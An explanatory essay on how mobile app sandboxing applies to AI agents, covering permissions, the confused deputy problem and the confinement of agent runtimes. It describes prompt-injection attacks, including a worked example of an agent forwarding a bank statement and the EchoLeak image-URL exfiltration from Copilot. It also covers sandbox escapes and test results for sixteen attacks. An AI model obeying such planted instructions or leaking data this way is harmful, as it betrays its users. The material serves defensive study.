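# Mobile app sandboxes and AI agents: which protections carry over and which do not

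## How mobile sandboxes work and what an AI agent is

A phone's operating system confines each installed app to a sandbox. The app has its own files and memory, and it can reach anything else on the phone, such as the camera, the address book or another app, only through services the system provides. Android and iOS, which run on nearly all smartphones, both work this way. An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls tools in a loop to reach a goal the user has set. A tool is any function the model can call, such as reading mail, running a command or fetching a web page. People give agents access to the same mail, files and accounts that the sandbox protects from misbehaving apps. How much of the phone's protection carries over to agents depends on how the sandbox works, and in particular on which parties its design treats as trusted.

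### A separate identity for every app

On a traditional desktop computer or server, a program runs under the account of the person who started it and can do whatever that person can do. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) points out that malicious code on such a machine often doesn't need to break through any security boundary. The operating system is working as designed when it lets ransomware encrypt a user's documents, because the user's account is allowed to change those files. The same is true when a program copies login tokens from the browser or keys from a cryptocurrency wallet.

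Android separates apps by adapting an old Unix mechanism. For decades, Unix systems had separated the people sharing a computer by giving each of them a numeric user ID and checking it whenever a program opened a file. Android gives each app its own user ID instead. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system also runs each app in its own process, and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls all access to files and hardware) enforces the separation. If app A tries to read app B's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails because A's user ID lacks the necessary rights. Because the kernel makes this check, it applies whatever programming language the app is written in. The compatibility rules in Android's *UID and Process Isolation* require every device to support this mechanism, but they allow suitably signed apps to share an ID.

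User IDs alone were too weak because Unix lets a file's owner decide who may read it. An app could expose its own data to every other app on the phone, and some did. Google added SELinux, which enforces a system-wide policy that individual apps cannot relax. Since Android 9, each ordinary app written for that version or later runs in its own SELinux sandbox, which prevents it from making its files readable by everyone. Android 8 had already reduced the set of requests that apps can make to the kernel. On a properly configured phone, escaping the sandbox now generally requires compromising the kernel.

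iOS reaches much the same result by a different route. Every third-party app runs as the same unprivileged user, named "mobile", according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, so the user ID does not tell one app from another. Each app instead receives a home directory at a random location when the user installs it, and the sandbox keeps it out of the files of other apps. What else an app may do depends on its entitlements. These are short entries inside the app that name the features it may use, and a digital signature covers them, so the app cannot alter them later. All apps from the App Store share a single sandbox profile, according to 8kSec's *Reading iOS Sandbox Profiles*, a guide from a security training firm, and the differences in what they may do come down to entitlements. Since iOS 13.4 the system has also kept the data of third-party apps in what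 Apple calls a Data Vault, which, as Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* has it, helps keep out even processes that do not run in a sandbox.

Apps still have to exchange data. A user who wants to send a photo from a gallery app to a messaging app opens the share dialog and picks the messaging app. The gallery app has to offer the image, and the messaging app has to accept it. The system then transfers that one image and prevents the messaging app from using the same link to reach anything else. Mayrhofer and colleagues use this example to show that an apparently simple act involves four separate agreements, one from the user, one from the developer of each app and one from the platform.

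The system uses permissions to control access to resources that many apps want, such as contacts or the camera. A permission is a right that an app requests and the system enforces. For example, when an app asks Android's location service for the phone's position, the service checks whether that app's user ID holds the location permission. Android sorts permissions by risk and grants the harmless ones automatically at installation. For sensitive data, it requires a prompt, which the app may show while the user is working with it. For a few powerful rights, such as reading all notifications or installing other software, the app cannot show a prompt, and the user has to switch the right on in the settings. Two further classes cover preinstalled apps and components signed by the same developer.

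Google has changed the timing of permission requests more than once. Before Android 6, users accepted the whole list of permissions at installation. Google dropped this approach after research showed that people could not judge the list at that point. Android 10 let users allow access to location only while an app is in use, and Android 11 added one-time permission. Apple's system is similar in outline, and users can grant or revoke access to calendars, contacts, photos, the microphone and other data in the settings. According to Apple's platform security guide (2026), an app without permission to read health data receives an empty answer to its query, as if the user had recorded nothing. Otherwise, the refusal itself could reveal that the user was tracking a particular condition.

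Android's designers avoid broad permissions where they can. With the contacts picker, for example, an app receives only the contact the user chooses. The user selects the contact and grants access to it with the same tap.

### The check in the middle

Security engineers had a name for this kind of enforcement long before smartphones. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts what that would take. The resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concentrates on the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes a program to take over the operating system's controls. The systems of the day could not withstand such a user. Anderson notes that every known "tiger team", a group that tried to break into systems as a test, had so far succeeded. Even a failed attempt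 would not have shown that a system was secure, since a team can only reveal the flaws it finds. The panel also warned against adding security to a finished system.

This work led to the idea of the reference monitor, a check that covers every access, cannot be altered by the programs it governs, and is simple enough for people to verify. Phone kernels do fairly well on the first two conditions but rather badly on the third, because the Linux kernel is enormous. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that 59% of the kernel vulnerabilities that apps could reach ran through a single type of request, ioctl, which Android has restricted since version 6. Nobody can fully verify a check inside so much code, which is one reason Android uses several layers of protection.

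The sandbox is also designed on the assumption that the program it checks has a more or less fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this for Android. The developer builds an app for a certain set of tasks, selects the permissions those tasks need and presents them to the user. Anyone who doubts the selection can examine the app's code to see whether the app needs those permissions.

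### Whom the sandbox trusts

In the mobile security model, apps are untrusted. Android lets people install software from any source, so its designers assume that some of it will be hostile. The threats they list include apps that imitate the screens of other apps to collect passwords, apps that read what other apps display, and apps that inject false taps. The trusted parties are the platform (the kernel, the system services and the hardware beneath them) and the person who has unlocked the phone.

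The system treats the user's taps as consent and mostly doesn't question them. The lock screen is meant to ensure that the right person is tapping, but the system does much less to check whether a tap is wise. According to Apple's *About App Store security*, the iPhone's built-in protections "aren't engineered to protect against choices a user might be tricked into making". Apple relies on App Review for that, with automated scans and human reviewers examining each app and update before users can download it.

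A tap is also rather weak evidence that a person was there. Android 9 introduced Protected Confirmation for apps that need stronger evidence. The app asks the user to confirm a message on the screen by pressing a physical button, while secure hardware separate from the main system controls what the screen shows. Even an attacker who has taken over the kernel cannot produce a signed confirmation without the user's cooperation, a protection that ordinary permission prompts lack.

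The user shares control with the developer and the platform, so the short description was inaccurate in putting the user in charge. Mayrhofer and colleagues set out the rule that an action should go ahead only if all three consent to it. Consent here means any mechanism by which a party declares or enforces what it intends, and is unrelated to consent under privacy law. Developers consent through the code they sign. For instance, a debugging tool may inspect an app's memory only if the app's manifest allows it.

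Who controls a piece of data depends largely on where it is stored. The user controls files in shared storage, such as downloaded documents. Each app controls its private directory. The platform controls certain system records, including the list of permissions that users have granted. Android therefore has no permission prompt that would let a phone's owner give a game access to a banking app's private files.

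In a sense, this takes power away from the user, but the designers argue that users who cannot give such access cannot be tricked into giving it. When Google (2019) presented the model on its security blog, it said the most important principle was that apps are not "fully authorized agents for the user". The word "agents" did not refer to AI there, but the quoted phrase describes almost exactly what an AI agent is supposed to be.

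Mayrhofer and colleagues list several exceptions to the three-party rule. A VPN app, which routes the phone's internet traffic through another server, can observe and block the traffic of other apps without asking their developers. The justification is that the user benefits and has clearly agreed. Backups copy the private directories of apps unless the developer opts out. On a phone with a work profile, the employer is a fourth party whose policy can also block an action. Google tightened accessibility services, which let one app read and operate the screens of others, after they were abused. The platform is also in a somewhat awkward position because it is one of the three parties and enforces the agreement among them. Mayrhofer and colleagues answer that the platform consists of many components that restrain one another, though they concede that in practice some components still have more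 power than this ideal would allow.

On the iPhone the same parties have a say, although Apple describes this in terms of code signing, review and entitlements. Third-party code cannot run without a certificate from Apple, which verifies each developer's real identity before issuing one. Users can install apps only from the App Store, except in the European Union, where they can also use other marketplaces and developers' websites. Apps from those sources go through a lighter check that Apple calls notarization. Developers are also protected, because one app cannot read the passwords and keys that another has stored in the system's keychain unless the user explicitly approves. Here the user can overrule the developer, which the general rule on Android would not allow.

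### The agent loop

AI agents have no comparable rulebook, but they are built in a standard way. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only produces text. The agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including carrying out the model's tool calls.

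Pirch and colleagues trace the process with an example in which the user asks the agent to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime first combines the request, the earlier conversation, any stored notes (such as the user's home town) and a description of each available tool into one text, called the context. The model reads the context and writes its next step, in this case a call to the weather tool with the name of the town. The runtime recognises the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then reads the whole context again, including the forecast, and writes a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps.

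An agent's next action depends on everything in its context, including text that tools have just returned. Rules of conduct that the runtime places in the context, such as "never send passwords to anyone", are also only text for the model to read. Pirch and colleagues observe that later text can therefore override them. Training a model to respect such rules helps, but it does not make the model a reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves the remaining 1% for attackers to find.

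An AI agent also lacks the fixed purpose that phone sandboxes are designed around. Christodorescu and colleagues write that an agent has no app developer and no app, only a task in natural language that can change from one minute to the next. Reviewers can examine the runtime line by line, but they cannot examine in advance the sequence of actions the model will choose in response to future requests.

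Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A company with a calendar service, for example, can run an MCP server, a program that offers functions such as "list appointments" or "create appointment" in a form that any compatible agent can use. The runtime gives the model descriptions of these functions and sends the model's calls to the server. Some agents can also load skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task and sometimes include programs. Online marketplaces offered more than a million skills by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues.

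An agent needs access to be useful, so users give it a great deal. Pirch and colleagues describe what users give OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. It needs a key for the language model, the user's credentials for each service it operates, local files and third-party plugins. With these it handles mail and calendars, runs commands, controls smart home devices and in some cases trades shares. An agent that works inside a web browser may not need passwords, because it can use sessions where the user is already logged in. User authority is everything an agent may do in the user's name through the user's accounts, files and logged-in sessions. A phone app starts with almost none of this authority and has to ask for each piece, while an agent often receives a large share on the first day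 because it can't do its job without it.

### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

The obvious way to misuse an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in content the agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The content may be a web page, an email, a shared document or a tool's description. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, this takes no technical sophistication because attackers can write the instructions in plain English.

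They compare prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches and executes new code while it is running. The comparison helps explain why nobody can simply forbid agents from following instructions they receive while running. Tool descriptions are supposed to change what an agent does, because the agent learns from them how to use the tool. An agent summarising a bug report may find that it depends on a second report, and the summary would be poor if the agent ignored that reference. It is hard to tell helpful instructions from harmful ones when both arrive in the same form.

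iOS requires a valid signature on all executable code, which helps prevent third-party apps from loading unsigned code after review. Mayrhofer and colleagues consider a similar requirement for Android, but concede that malicious developers could get round it with interpreted code or with settings fetched from a server, because neither counts as executable code. An injected prompt gets past the signature requirement in the same way, because the kernel treats it as data read by a properly signed program.

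A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to misuse it. The term goes back to 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) was stored in a directory called SYSX. The operators had given it a licence to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user chose. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. When a user gave BILL as the file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the output replaced the billing records.

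Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write any file in SYSX, but some people have good reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL is not the only sensitive file, and the programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever someone added another. In his view, the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators granted the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who started it, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to "switch hats" between them, but some applications soon needed more than two hats.

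Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no rights over BILL would have no capability for it to give. Android's contacts picker follows much the same principle.

An agent with user authority is a deputy in Hardy's sense, and it is more exposed than the compiler was. The person who misled the compiler had an account at Tymshare and used a field meant for file names. Someone who writes an injected prompt may have no account on any system the user relies on, and the instruction can arrive in any text the agent reads. *Security Like It's 1977*, by the security vendor Semgrep, quotes passages in which Red Hat and Microsoft use Hardy's term to discuss the risks of MCP. Microsoft warns that injection through MCP could even let an attacker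 run code on the machine remotely.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains a line telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the runtime calls the mail tool with the user's own login, unless it first shows an approval prompt and the user declines. The agent has not opened another app's private directory or used a permission it lacks, and the mail service receives a valid request from a logged-in customer. The statement is sent even though the kernel's separation between apps is intact. The sandbox depends on distinguishing an untrusted program from the trusted person using it, so some of its guarantees may no longer protect the user when the program acts as the user.

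## The case for confining agents as operating systems confine programs

In the example of the morning's mail, the bank statement goes out because the agent runtime carries out whatever call the model writes. Pirch and colleagues argue that the runtime should not trust the model that far. They compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as a logged-in user and the runtime as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. Skills correspond to programs a user can install and run, and the context corresponds to working memory. Agents of this kind also have a gateway, which receives messages from outside and controls who may talk to the agent. It corresponds to the network interface.

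The comparison puts the model in the position of a user on the older kind of shared computer that Anderson's panel examined in 1972, where any user might be hostile. On a phone, by contrast, the user is trusted. Even an honest user of a shared computer can fall for a phishing email and start a malicious program. The kernel keeps that program out of other people's files, regardless of why the user started it. Pirch and colleagues want the runtime to offer the same protection against the model. They assume that an attacker can make the model write any tool call, and they rely on the rest of the system to limit the damage.

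### Why assume the worst of the model

The assumption is still reasonable, even though training has made models much harder to mislead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, in a test of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7, attackers succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt their approach. These results are good for a model but would be bad for an access check.

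Some attacks also contain no sign that the model could detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. In its view, only defences outside the model would have worked: blocking the outgoing connection and restricting file access so that Claude could not reach the credentials.

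Written rules are weaker still. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent runtimes, most of them for programming. One runtime, OpenCode, tells the model in its editing tool's description that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but the tool's code contains no such check. A model that follows the description will read the file first, but the runtime would carry out the edit even if it didn't.

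Most OpenClaw-type agents have little beneath the model to enforce restrictions. According to Pirch and colleagues, the runtime, the tools, the agent's stored notes and its access to files all operate at the same privilege level. On a phone, an app cannot switch off the kernel's checks because the kernel runs with more privilege than the app. If an agent's checks are part of the same program as everything else, a tool that can write to the program's files may be able to remove those checks.

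### What carries over and what has to change

The most familiar protection is to restrict which files a program can see. Linux can start a program in a namespace, where it sees only the files, processes and network connections that someone has chosen to make available. A misled agent in a namespace cannot read private documents elsewhere on the machine or rewrite its own code. Choosing the files is difficult because an app keeps the same private directory, while the files an agent needs depend on what the user has just asked for. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user selects a folder, and the system can allow reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion.

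A separate process or virtual machine limits both what the agent's code can do and what it can see. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still escape the simulated machine. Designers have to decide what to put inside the boundary. IronClaw, a security-focused agent modelled on OpenClaw, runs its tools in WebAssembly, a format that lets the host program closely control what the code can reach, but it does not confine tools it uses through MCP this way. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, puts an entire OpenClaw agent inside a container, which leaves fewer ways around the boundary.

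Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed during startup, the user had no agent. The engineers then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. They also moved local MCP servers out, because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Those servers are now treated like any other software the user installs. Isolation also created a problem that the engineers had not expected, because the security software companies use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve a record of events afterwards, but they cannot watch the agent live.

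Network allowlists, which name the addresses an agent may contact, can stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's server or fetching malicious code. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same limits have to cover web browsing, email, messaging and shell commands (text commands to the operating system), or an attacker will use whichever route remains open. Whoever writes the list also has to consider what each address offers. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, because the product does not work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service, and the filter let them through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic's engineers now treat each entry as a "capability grant" that covers everything available at that address. Their filter accepts only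 requests that carry the session's own token.

Credentials need more adaptation than files do, because an agent often has to use a password or key that it should never see. One solution is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox and add it to requests as they leave, which Anthropic offers as an option in Claude Code. Commands inside the sandbox see a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays their network traffic) replaces it with the real value when a request goes to an approved host. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights, which the system can revoke separately. These arrangements prevent an attacker from copying a key and using it for months, but a misled agent can still use the key to make a harmful request during the session.

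Unlike the other protections, logs do not stop an action as it happens. They help people find out later what an agent did, so the agent must not be able to edit them. Operating systems can make a log append-only, so that programs can add entries but not change old ones. Most of the agents Pirch and colleagues looked at write to an ordinary file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. The researchers recommend that only the runtime write the log, and that it record permission checks, changes to the agent's memory and skill installations as well as tool calls. Such a log contains a lot of private material, so access to it needs limits too. Even an intact log may not reveal an attack, because, as Anthropic notes, after a successful injection it shows only an authorised request that went through.

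Pirch and colleagues also discuss phone-style permissions, which could stop a weather skill from reading mail. However, IronClaw has only four broad permissions, and the other agents offer little that is more specific. A kernel has a fixed set of system calls, but many agents let a skill add or replace tools, so a call to a trusted tool may run a substitute. The researchers therefore want the runtime to fix the list of tools and check the arguments of each call. They also favour memory-safe programming languages and a small trusted core, but warn that moving code out of the core helps only if that code also loses privileges.

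The protection that stops data from being run as instructions hardly carries over to AI agents. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and block the execution of anything in it. Language models have no equivalent, since they receive instructions and data as one text. The researchers propose labelling untrusted text with its origin and having the runtime check the resulting tool calls, but they do not regard existing defences against prompt injection as a firm boundary. None of the agents they examined kept the results of different tools separate in the context.

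Much of this adaptation is necessary because an ordinary kernel manages files, processes and connections, while an agent also handles requests, memories and plans. *AgentKernel* (2026), a later design along the same lines, therefore has two layers. The existing kernel still manages memory, devices and low-level isolation. A new layer above it controls who may speak for whom, which content may enter the context, and how much trust a stored memory inherits from its source. If the upper layer makes a mistake, the lower one still limits what tools can do to the machine.

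### How makers sandbox coding agents

Coding agents write programs and run them on a developer's computer, and several makers now confine them with the operating system's mechanisms. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the default settings of Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex can read files, and can edit them and run commands within the current project folder, but its commands have no network access. It must ask before editing anything elsewhere or going online. Inside the project folder, Codex's settings and the records of the version-control system Git are read-only. Apple's Seatbelt framework enforces these limits on a Mac, and the bubblewrap tool does so on Linux.

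The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers treats secrets more strictly, making them available while it installs the software a project needs and removing them before the agent starts work. By default, web searches use an index OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to text an attacker has just planted on a live page. Internally, OpenAI uses a managed list of expected and forbidden destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Users can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals with a single option, which OpenAI does not recommend.

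The code editor Zed has also made sandboxing the default for its agent's terminal and for the tool that fetches web pages. The agent cannot write outside the project, change Git's records or use the network. It can ask the user for more access and give a reason, but it cannot request write access to Git's records, because code it left there could later run outside the sandbox. Cursor, another editor, has similar defaults for terminal commands.

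Claude Code has a sandbox too, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. Once a user turns it on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. The list of permitted network domains starts empty. Commands can still read nearly every file on the computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user excludes them. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead, while local MCP servers have the user's full access. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has set it to stop. Anthropic describes containers and virtual machines as ways to confine the entire program.

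The makers' documents contain few measurements. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the boundary made fairly safe. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the figure does not show how many attacks the sandbox prevented. NVIDIA recommends that companies have the operating system block changes to sensitive files even when the user has approved them, which prevents a careless click from undoing the protection.

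Even so, the boundary is hard to draw. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report bypasses in Codex, Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Nearly all of them worked because a trusted program outside the sandbox relied on something the agent had written inside it. Three vendors have fixed the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, while Google gave its two reports a lower priority. The phone sandbox is less prone to this problem because other apps do not normally read files in an app's private directory, whereas a developer's other tools routinely read the files in a coding agent's project folder.

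### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, which users can extend with skills from almost anywhere. They left out coding agents because their makers control those environments more tightly. OpenClaw clearly needed testing because it had accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical, since its release in November 2025.

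The researchers divided such agents into four groups and chose the agent with the most GitHub stars from each. OpenClaw represents agents that put features first, and IronClaw those that put security first. Nanobot represents agents kept deliberately small, with fewer than 6,000 lines of code in its core. NemoClaw represents wrappers, which add protection around an existing agent without rewriting it. The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever they could. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default because it works only on Linux, but they turned it on, as the project advises.

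They then tried 16 attacks. Eleven came from a person who had permission to send the agent messages, and five from a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to the same saved state before every test so that no attack could benefit from an earlier one. They judged the outcome using eBPF, a Linux kernel facility that lets small monitoring programs observe events such as a write to a protected file, rather than relying on the agent's own account. They extended the monitoring to any processes the agent started. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of up to three trials. The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

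| Attacks directed at | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interface to tools (2) | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills (5) | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 | 5 |
| The sandbox around the host machine (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and audits (2) | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
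| All 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Every attack on OpenClaw succeeded. Its developers had published a threat model and accompanying rules, but the code fell well short of them. For instance, the skill auditor detected one kind of dangerous command only when it was laid out in a particular way.

Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but the totals are not quite comparable. Four of the attacks could not apply to IronClaw, mostly because it lacks the features they use, so it failed seven of twelve, while Nanobot failed seven of fifteen. Nanobot was the only agent to block all five attacks on the host machine, which tried to alter the agent's code, extract its basic instructions, read secrets from its environment, steal stored credentials and change its settings. The attack on settings worked against IronClaw because of what Pirch and colleagues regard as a minor mistake.

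NemoClaw is the clearest test of confinement because it wraps an unmodified OpenClaw. The wrapper stopped four of the five attacks on the host, all but the extraction of the basic instructions. It also prevented the agent from fetching arbitrary web addresses, which none of the other three did. But both attacks on the logs succeeded, and so did all five attacks on isolation between users and skills, which remained as exposed to one another as they were without the wrapper.

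The choice of model also made a difference. When the researchers repeated the tests on OpenClaw, 11 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. They conclude that the model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is hard to accept for OpenClaw, where the count dropped from 16 to five. However, they did not keep adapting the attacks to the stronger models, as a determined attacker would.

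IronClaw's results support the case for confinement better. Seven attacks succeeded against it with three of the models and six with GPT-5.5, but the four attacks that its sandbox blocked failed with every model. A boundary in the runtime should hold whichever model is running, because it does not depend on the model's judgement. GPT-5.5 also sent an unauthorised message when it ran in IronClaw but not when it ran in OpenClaw, so a model that refuses in one runtime may comply in another.

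### The two attacks that no agent stopped

In the main tests, two attacks worked against all four agents. In one, a person gave the agent a secret, and someone else allowed to message that agent asked for it and got it. In the other, the agent followed an attacker's instructions to send a message to an outsider.

One user can steal another's data from these agents because their designers did not copy the separate user IDs that Unix and Android use. The agents serve everyone who writes to them from one store of conversations and files, so a sandbox around the agent does not separate one person's data from another's. When GPT-5.5 ran in IronClaw, it gave a partial defence by redacting the other person's secret after reading it, whereas an operating system would have refused to open the file.

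Pirch and colleagues suggest a fairly conventional remedy, which is to give each person a separate session store and workspace. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise advises separate environments for users who must not share data. A family that wants its assistant to remember everyone's appointments would then need a deliberate way to share them, much as phone apps use the share dialog. An agent that only one person talks to is not exposed to this attack, but it may still be exposed to theft between skills, which succeeded against every agent where the test applied.

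Unauthorised messages are harder to prevent. NemoClaw filters network traffic, but it has to let the agent reach the messaging service because the owner uses that service to talk to it. Messages to the owner and to strangers go to the same server, so the filter would have to check the recipient's account. The runtime can do this because each tool call names the recipient. Pirch and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, and note that every agent readily wrote to outsiders, although the agents are designed to reply to people who have written first.

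An agent that only replies to messages can be restricted to answering the person who wrote to it. But many users also want an agent to write to people it has never contacted, for example to find a plumber or arrange dinner with six friends. A fixed list of recipients would block some of these messages, and a list long enough to allow them all might include the person an attacker wants to reach. Operating systems offer little guidance here, because a kernel allows or blocks a program's connections without information about what the user wanted the program to do.

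## The case that a sandbox misses the main danger

NemoClaw's wrapper stopped most of the attacks on the host machine, but the agent inside it still wrote to an outsider when an attacker told it to. The case against relying on confinement starts from results like this. An agent can do much of its serious harm through actions its user has allowed, and a stronger boundary doesn't prevent those actions.

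### The checks on a stolen bank statement

Suppose a developer has carefully sandboxed an agent. It runs in its own process with its own directory, and a network filter lets it reach only the user's mail service, the calendar service and the company that runs the model. A proxy holds the user's credentials, and the agent cannot edit its log. The user lets the agent send mail without asking because it often answers invitations. The user asks it to read the day's mail and enter a proposed meeting in the calendar. A message from a colleague suggests Thursday at ten. Another message, from a stranger, tells the agent to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address.

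1. The kernel checks whether the agent runtime may start. The user opened it and its signature is valid, so the kernel starts it in its own process.
2. The runtime requests the day's mail. The network filter finds the mail service on its list and lets the request through.
3. The proxy adds the user's token. The mail service accepts the token and returns the day's messages, including the stranger's.
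4. The runtime adds the messages to the context. The processor treats them as data, and none of the text runs as machine code.
5. The model follows the stranger's message and writes a call to search the mailbox for the bank statement. The runtime confirms that the search tool is on its fixed list and that the call has the right form.
6. The mail service checks the token again and returns the statement, which belongs to the user.
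7. The model writes a call to forward the statement. The runtime confirms that the user allows the agent to send mail and that the outside address is a valid one.
8. The network filter finds the same mail service on its list and lets the request through.
9. The mail service confirms that the token covers sending as well as reading, and delivers the message.
10. The model writes a call to create the meeting. The calendar service accepts the user's token, and the meeting appears on Thursday at ten.

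Every check applied its own rule correctly, but a stranger now has the bank statement. The log accurately records the permitted requests. The user finds the meeting in the calendar, so they have no particular reason to read the log.

A read-only mail token would have stopped this theft, if someone had known beforehand that the task would involve no replies. But the agent would still have needed to write to the calendar, and many calendar services email an invitation to each guest on an event. The agent could have sent the account details to the stranger by creating a second event with the stranger as a guest and the details in the description.

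Suppose the user had asked the agent to forward the same statement to an accountant. The runtime would have made much the same calls, with a different address in one field, and all the checks should pass. A sandbox controls whether a program may reach a resource. Whether forwarding the statement does harm depends on whose instruction the agent followed and for what purpose, and none of the ten steps checks either. By step 5, the origin of the instruction is also hard to recover, because the runtime has combined the user's request and the stranger's message into one text.

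The agent also cannot ignore what it reads in the mail, because it takes the meeting's day and time from a message that the user did not write. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between a harmful injection and a useful change of plan depends on the origin of the text that caused the change and on how far the change goes. A web browser can usually identify a script's origin because the page loads it from a stated address, but an agent has no equally reliable record of where an instruction came from.

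They also point out that a check needs to operate at a level where it can tell what a request means. It is easy to write a rule about an Android app's request to read the contacts, but agents that operate a browser work through clicks and keystrokes. In one attack they describe, text in a bug report led OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to an attacker's page. Operator then opened the settings page of another site where the user was logged in, copied personal details and pasted them into a box on the attacker's page. A rule about clicking and pasting could hardly have distinguished this from ordinary work.

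### The Copilot flaw

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. Copilot can read the mail and files its user can read. At the time it could not send mail on its own, so it already had the restriction that would have stopped step 9.

Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an attacker could still get data out. When the user later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions hidden in the email. It puts confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The user's program fetches the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

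Microsoft had three defences against this attack. A classifier checked for injected prompts, but the email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The program could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched other pages on request. Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with Cowork's list of approved network addresses.

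The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published in June. The researchers had demonstrated the theft, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Microsoft still rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

A stricter filter would probably have kept the data in during this attack, since two of the three defences seem to have been ordinary filters with ordinary gaps. That supports the case for confinement, but it deals only with the way out. The researchers also objected to an earlier step, saying in words quoted by TechRepublic that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data". Copilot's permissions could not express that rule, because the same user was entitled to read both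 the email and the confidential files. Reddy and Gujral recommend that such systems consider where content came from when they grant access. They report that Microsoft added options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some situations, though its answers may then leave out something relevant.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection that attackers could use to steal data from an assistant in commercial use. Willison (2025) instead describes it as an extended variant of an attack already familiar from a dozen products. Willison argues that the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An earlier Copilot flaw, which Christodorescu and colleagues include among their case studies, also fits this description, though the user had to click a link. The mail agent also has all three properties,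 each because the task requires it or the user finds it convenient.

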